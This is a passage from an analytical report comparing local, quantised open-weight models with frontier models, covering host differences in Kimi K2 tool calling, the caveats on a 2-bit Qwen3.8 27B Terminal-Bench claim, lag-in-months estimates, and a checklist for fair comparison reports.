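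Other companies host open-weight models too, and their copies behave differently. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, began checking them after users complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable at calling tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. It records whether the model calls a tool where Moonshot's own copy does, and whether each call has the required format. These are some of the results for the 0905 version of K2 in November 2025:

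| Host or program | Tool calls | Share in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% |

vLLM and SGLang are programs that anyone can install, and the rest are hosted services. An agent that made 20 tool calls through Together's copy would have had to recover from five or six malformed ones. Nebius's copy called tools only half as often as Moonshot's. Moonshot sells access to its own copy, so it has an interest in these results, but it has published the test script and half of the requests.

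Many of the causes are unrelated to the weights. Moonshot's service renames the identifiers of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, because malformed identifiers can lead the model to write malformed calls. Moonshot advises other hosts to do the same, and to force the output into the required format as the model writes it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of K2 that have corrected chat templates.

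Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces the correct settings when the model reasons. Moonshot still found later that its own copy of the model and another company's scored very differently on one evaluation, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Its expanded checks include a mathematics competition with very long answers, to catch cache errors and quantisation damage that short tests miss. An open-weight model run at home can have the same faults, and its user usually has less time to find them.

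### "The level of Opus 4.7"

Migdał's 2-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B fell noticeably below BF16 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but he puts it at "the level of Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro". His link leads to the leaderboard's entries for Terminus 2, where Terminal-Bench lists Opus 4.7 at 66.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.3%. He adds that this is far from the frontier. Even the comparison with Opus 4.7 depends on settings that differ between the two sides:

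| | 2-bit Qwen3.8 27B | Opus 4.7 on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10.7 GB file, about 3.1 bits per weight | Not public |
| Time limit | 3 hours per task | Standard limits |
| Reasoning effort | xhigh, the highest level | Not listed |
| Context window | 98k tokens | Not listed |
| Where the model ran | llama.cpp on rented cards | Anthropic's service |

The standard limits in the third column are inferred, because the rules for Terminal-Bench's first leaderboard required them and the command Terminal-Bench publishes for version 2.1 doesn't change them.

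Other models' results give a rough idea of how much Opus 4.7 would gain from Migdał's more generous limits. Mythos Preview gained 10 points from longer limits and corrected tasks together. The corrections alone raised the seven models in the Terminus 2 column above by an average of 2.5 points, so the longer limits probably added 7 or 8. Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% in Terminus 2 according to Snorkel AI and 78.2% in Terminus according to Qwen, a difference of 14 points. Qwen lists that model as "Opus4.6 Max", so higher reasoning effort may explain part of the difference, and longer time limits may explain more. Gains of 8 to 14 points would put Opus 4.7 at roughly 74 to 80%, well above the 2-bit file's score.

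Qwen's own table supports this estimate. In it, Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7, scores 5.2 points higher than Qwen3.8 27B at BF16. The 2-bit file did worse than the BF16 version. If the 2-bit file and Opus 4.7 were run with more similar settings, the 2-bit file would probably score more than 5 points lower.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the 2-bit file's score comes from one attempt at each of the 89 tasks, its 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. The leaderboard's scores are based on five attempts per task, but they can still shift. Snorkel AI's later copy lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 at 65.6% instead of 70.3%.

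Migdał's result therefore shows only that a 10.7 GB model, given three hours per task, passed about as many of these tasks as Opus 4.7 did under tighter limits. That is impressive for a model whose file fits on a 12 GB card, but it doesn't make the two models equally capable. The local model also used a 98k context window, which needs about 7 GB more memory.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 also separates strong models less and less. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% in Terminus 2. The harder version 3.0 separates models much more. On version 2.1, the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored about three quarters as much as Opus 4.8 (58.6% against 78.9%), both in Claude Code. On version 3.0, the newer GLM 5.2 scored about a quarter as much (5.1% against 21.1%), according to Terminal-Bench. A local model that looks close to the frontier on an older test may be far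 behind on a harder one.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by running the frontier model too, instead of copying its score. One pass through the 89 tasks costs about $87 at the $0.98 per task that Vals AI recorded for Opus 4.7 on version 2.0, or about $45 at the $0.50 it recorded for Opus 5.5 on version 2.1. Longer time limits would probably raise these costs, but Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented cards for the local runs alone.

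Running both models in the same harness with the same limits comes closest to comparing the models themselves. Running each in the harness that suits it best compares what a user would get. The harness table shows that the two tests can favor different models, so both tests are worth running if the budget allows.

### A software business that uses both

In June 2026, Ellis described running local Qwen models on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics card, at his infrastructure software company. The card paid for itself in the first two or three months and still serves a specific need in the business. But he uses Claude or Codex for most of his work and doesn't trust the local models without supervision. He says Qwen's worst faults are infinite loops and hallucination, and finds them most common when people quantise the model to fit a consumer card.

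Ellis also explains why a benchmark can understate the gap between local and frontier models for his work. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so people on social media concluded that local models were only about 12% behind. The benchmark's tasks come from Python projects, whose code mostly does one thing at a time. Ellis's company writes distributed systems in Go, where many parts run at once and an error in one can surface in another.

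Even if we take the benchmark at face value, the gap is larger than it sounds, because Qwen3.6 failed twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8 (22.8% against 11.4%). That means more checking for someone who reviews every result, and it may rule out the local model for someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight.

Ellis argues for local models partly on cost and privacy. Individuals can buy heavy use of a frontier model for $200 a month, a price he thinks the sellers subsidise. For companies that pay per token, buying a card becomes cheaper much sooner, especially if they run agents in loops. Some of his customers are also strict about where their data goes.

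This is one company's experience with an older model than Qwen3.8 27B, and the loops he blames on quantisation may also have other causes. The tests in an earlier section gave conflicting results on whether lower precision adds loops. But his account covers how much supervision a model needs on work that nobody designed as a test, which benchmarks leave out.

### What a gap in months measures

Several groups express the distance between open and closed models as a lag in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates the lag by taking an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, finding the earliest closed model with the same score, and counting the months between their releases. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag, at 9.8 months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the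 shortest, at 2.2 months.

How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a broad index of capabilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, equal to 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the average lag at around three months. A lag in months doesn't directly measure how much better the leading model is, because the same lag means a larger capability gap when the frontier is advancing faster.

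These figures compare the strongest open-weight models of any size, and hardly any of them run on a home machine. Kimi K2.6 takes up 544 GiB even in a 4-bit copy. The gaps also depend on the precision, host and context window used for each score. They describe what a company with a rack of servers can get from open weights, so "four months" doesn't measure how far Qwen3.8 27B on a 24 GB card trails the frontier.

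Epoch AI asked the home user's question more directly in August 2025. It compared frontier models with the best open models small enough for one gaming card, up to about 28 billion weights for an RTX 4090 and 40 billion for an RTX 5090. The small models were 6 to 12 months behind on average:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU Pro | 7.3 months |
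| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote for the better answer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI estimates that a model with 27 billion weights just fits on an RTX 4090, using 22.2 GiB in total. The weights take 13.6 GiB at 0.54 bytes (about 4.3 bits) each, an 8-bit cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB, and the program itself takes about 2 GiB. For Qwen3.8 27B, the weight estimate is low because a Q4_K_M file uses about 4.9 bits per weight, and the cache estimate is far too high because the model needs only about 0.6 GB for 8,000 tokens, even at 16 bits. A model of this size therefore fits with a longer window than Epoch AI assumed.

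The scores are a bigger problem. Epoch AI used the memory limit to choose which models to count, but it took their scores from Artificial Analysis, the developers and its own tests, and did not rerun the models as 4-bit files with 8,000 tokens of context. Reasoning models would do much worse under those conditions, because Epoch AI notes that some of these models average 20,000 tokens of output, more than twice what that window holds.

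The lag for someone with a home machine is therefore probably longer than 6 to 12 months. The 4-bit weights should add little to the lag for a model of this size. A short window could add much more, depending on the task, and the LM Arena figure suggests that people notice a gap that benchmarks only partly measure. The 6-to-12-month estimate is also more than a year old.

### The least a fair report must state

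A report comparing a local model with a frontier model should give the following details for both, because readers can't judge the comparison without them. If the frontier developer doesn't disclose one, the report should state that.

| Detail | Local model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| File | Maker, file name and hash | Exact model name and date of the run |
| Bits | Bits per weight, and precision of the KV cache | Usually undisclosed |
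| Window | Limit that the program enforced, and when compaction started | The service's limit, and any token budget per task |
| Program | Name, version, chat template and sampling settings | The service or host, and any settings it allowed |
| Harness | Name, version and tools | The same, even if it is a different harness |
| Effort | Level, and average reasoning tokens per answer | Level, or the default if the service hides it |
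| Runs | Attempts per task, margin of error and share of answers cut off | The same |
| Cost | Price or rent of the hardware, and electricity | Charge per task |
| Time | Limit and average time per task, and tokens per second | Limit and average time per task |

For agent tasks, the report should also describe the computer that ran them, because tight memory or processor limits can lower the score.

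Most published comparisons report too little about at least one of the models. Migdał gives the model file, context window, cache precision, llama.cpp build, reasoning effort, time limit and total cost of his runs, so readers can check his claim about Opus 4.7 in detail. The leaderboard he compares it with gives the harness, number of attempts and margin of error, but not the reasoning effort, cost or time. Vals AI lists cost, tokens and time per task for each model, which makes its figures more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a service or buy a graphics card.
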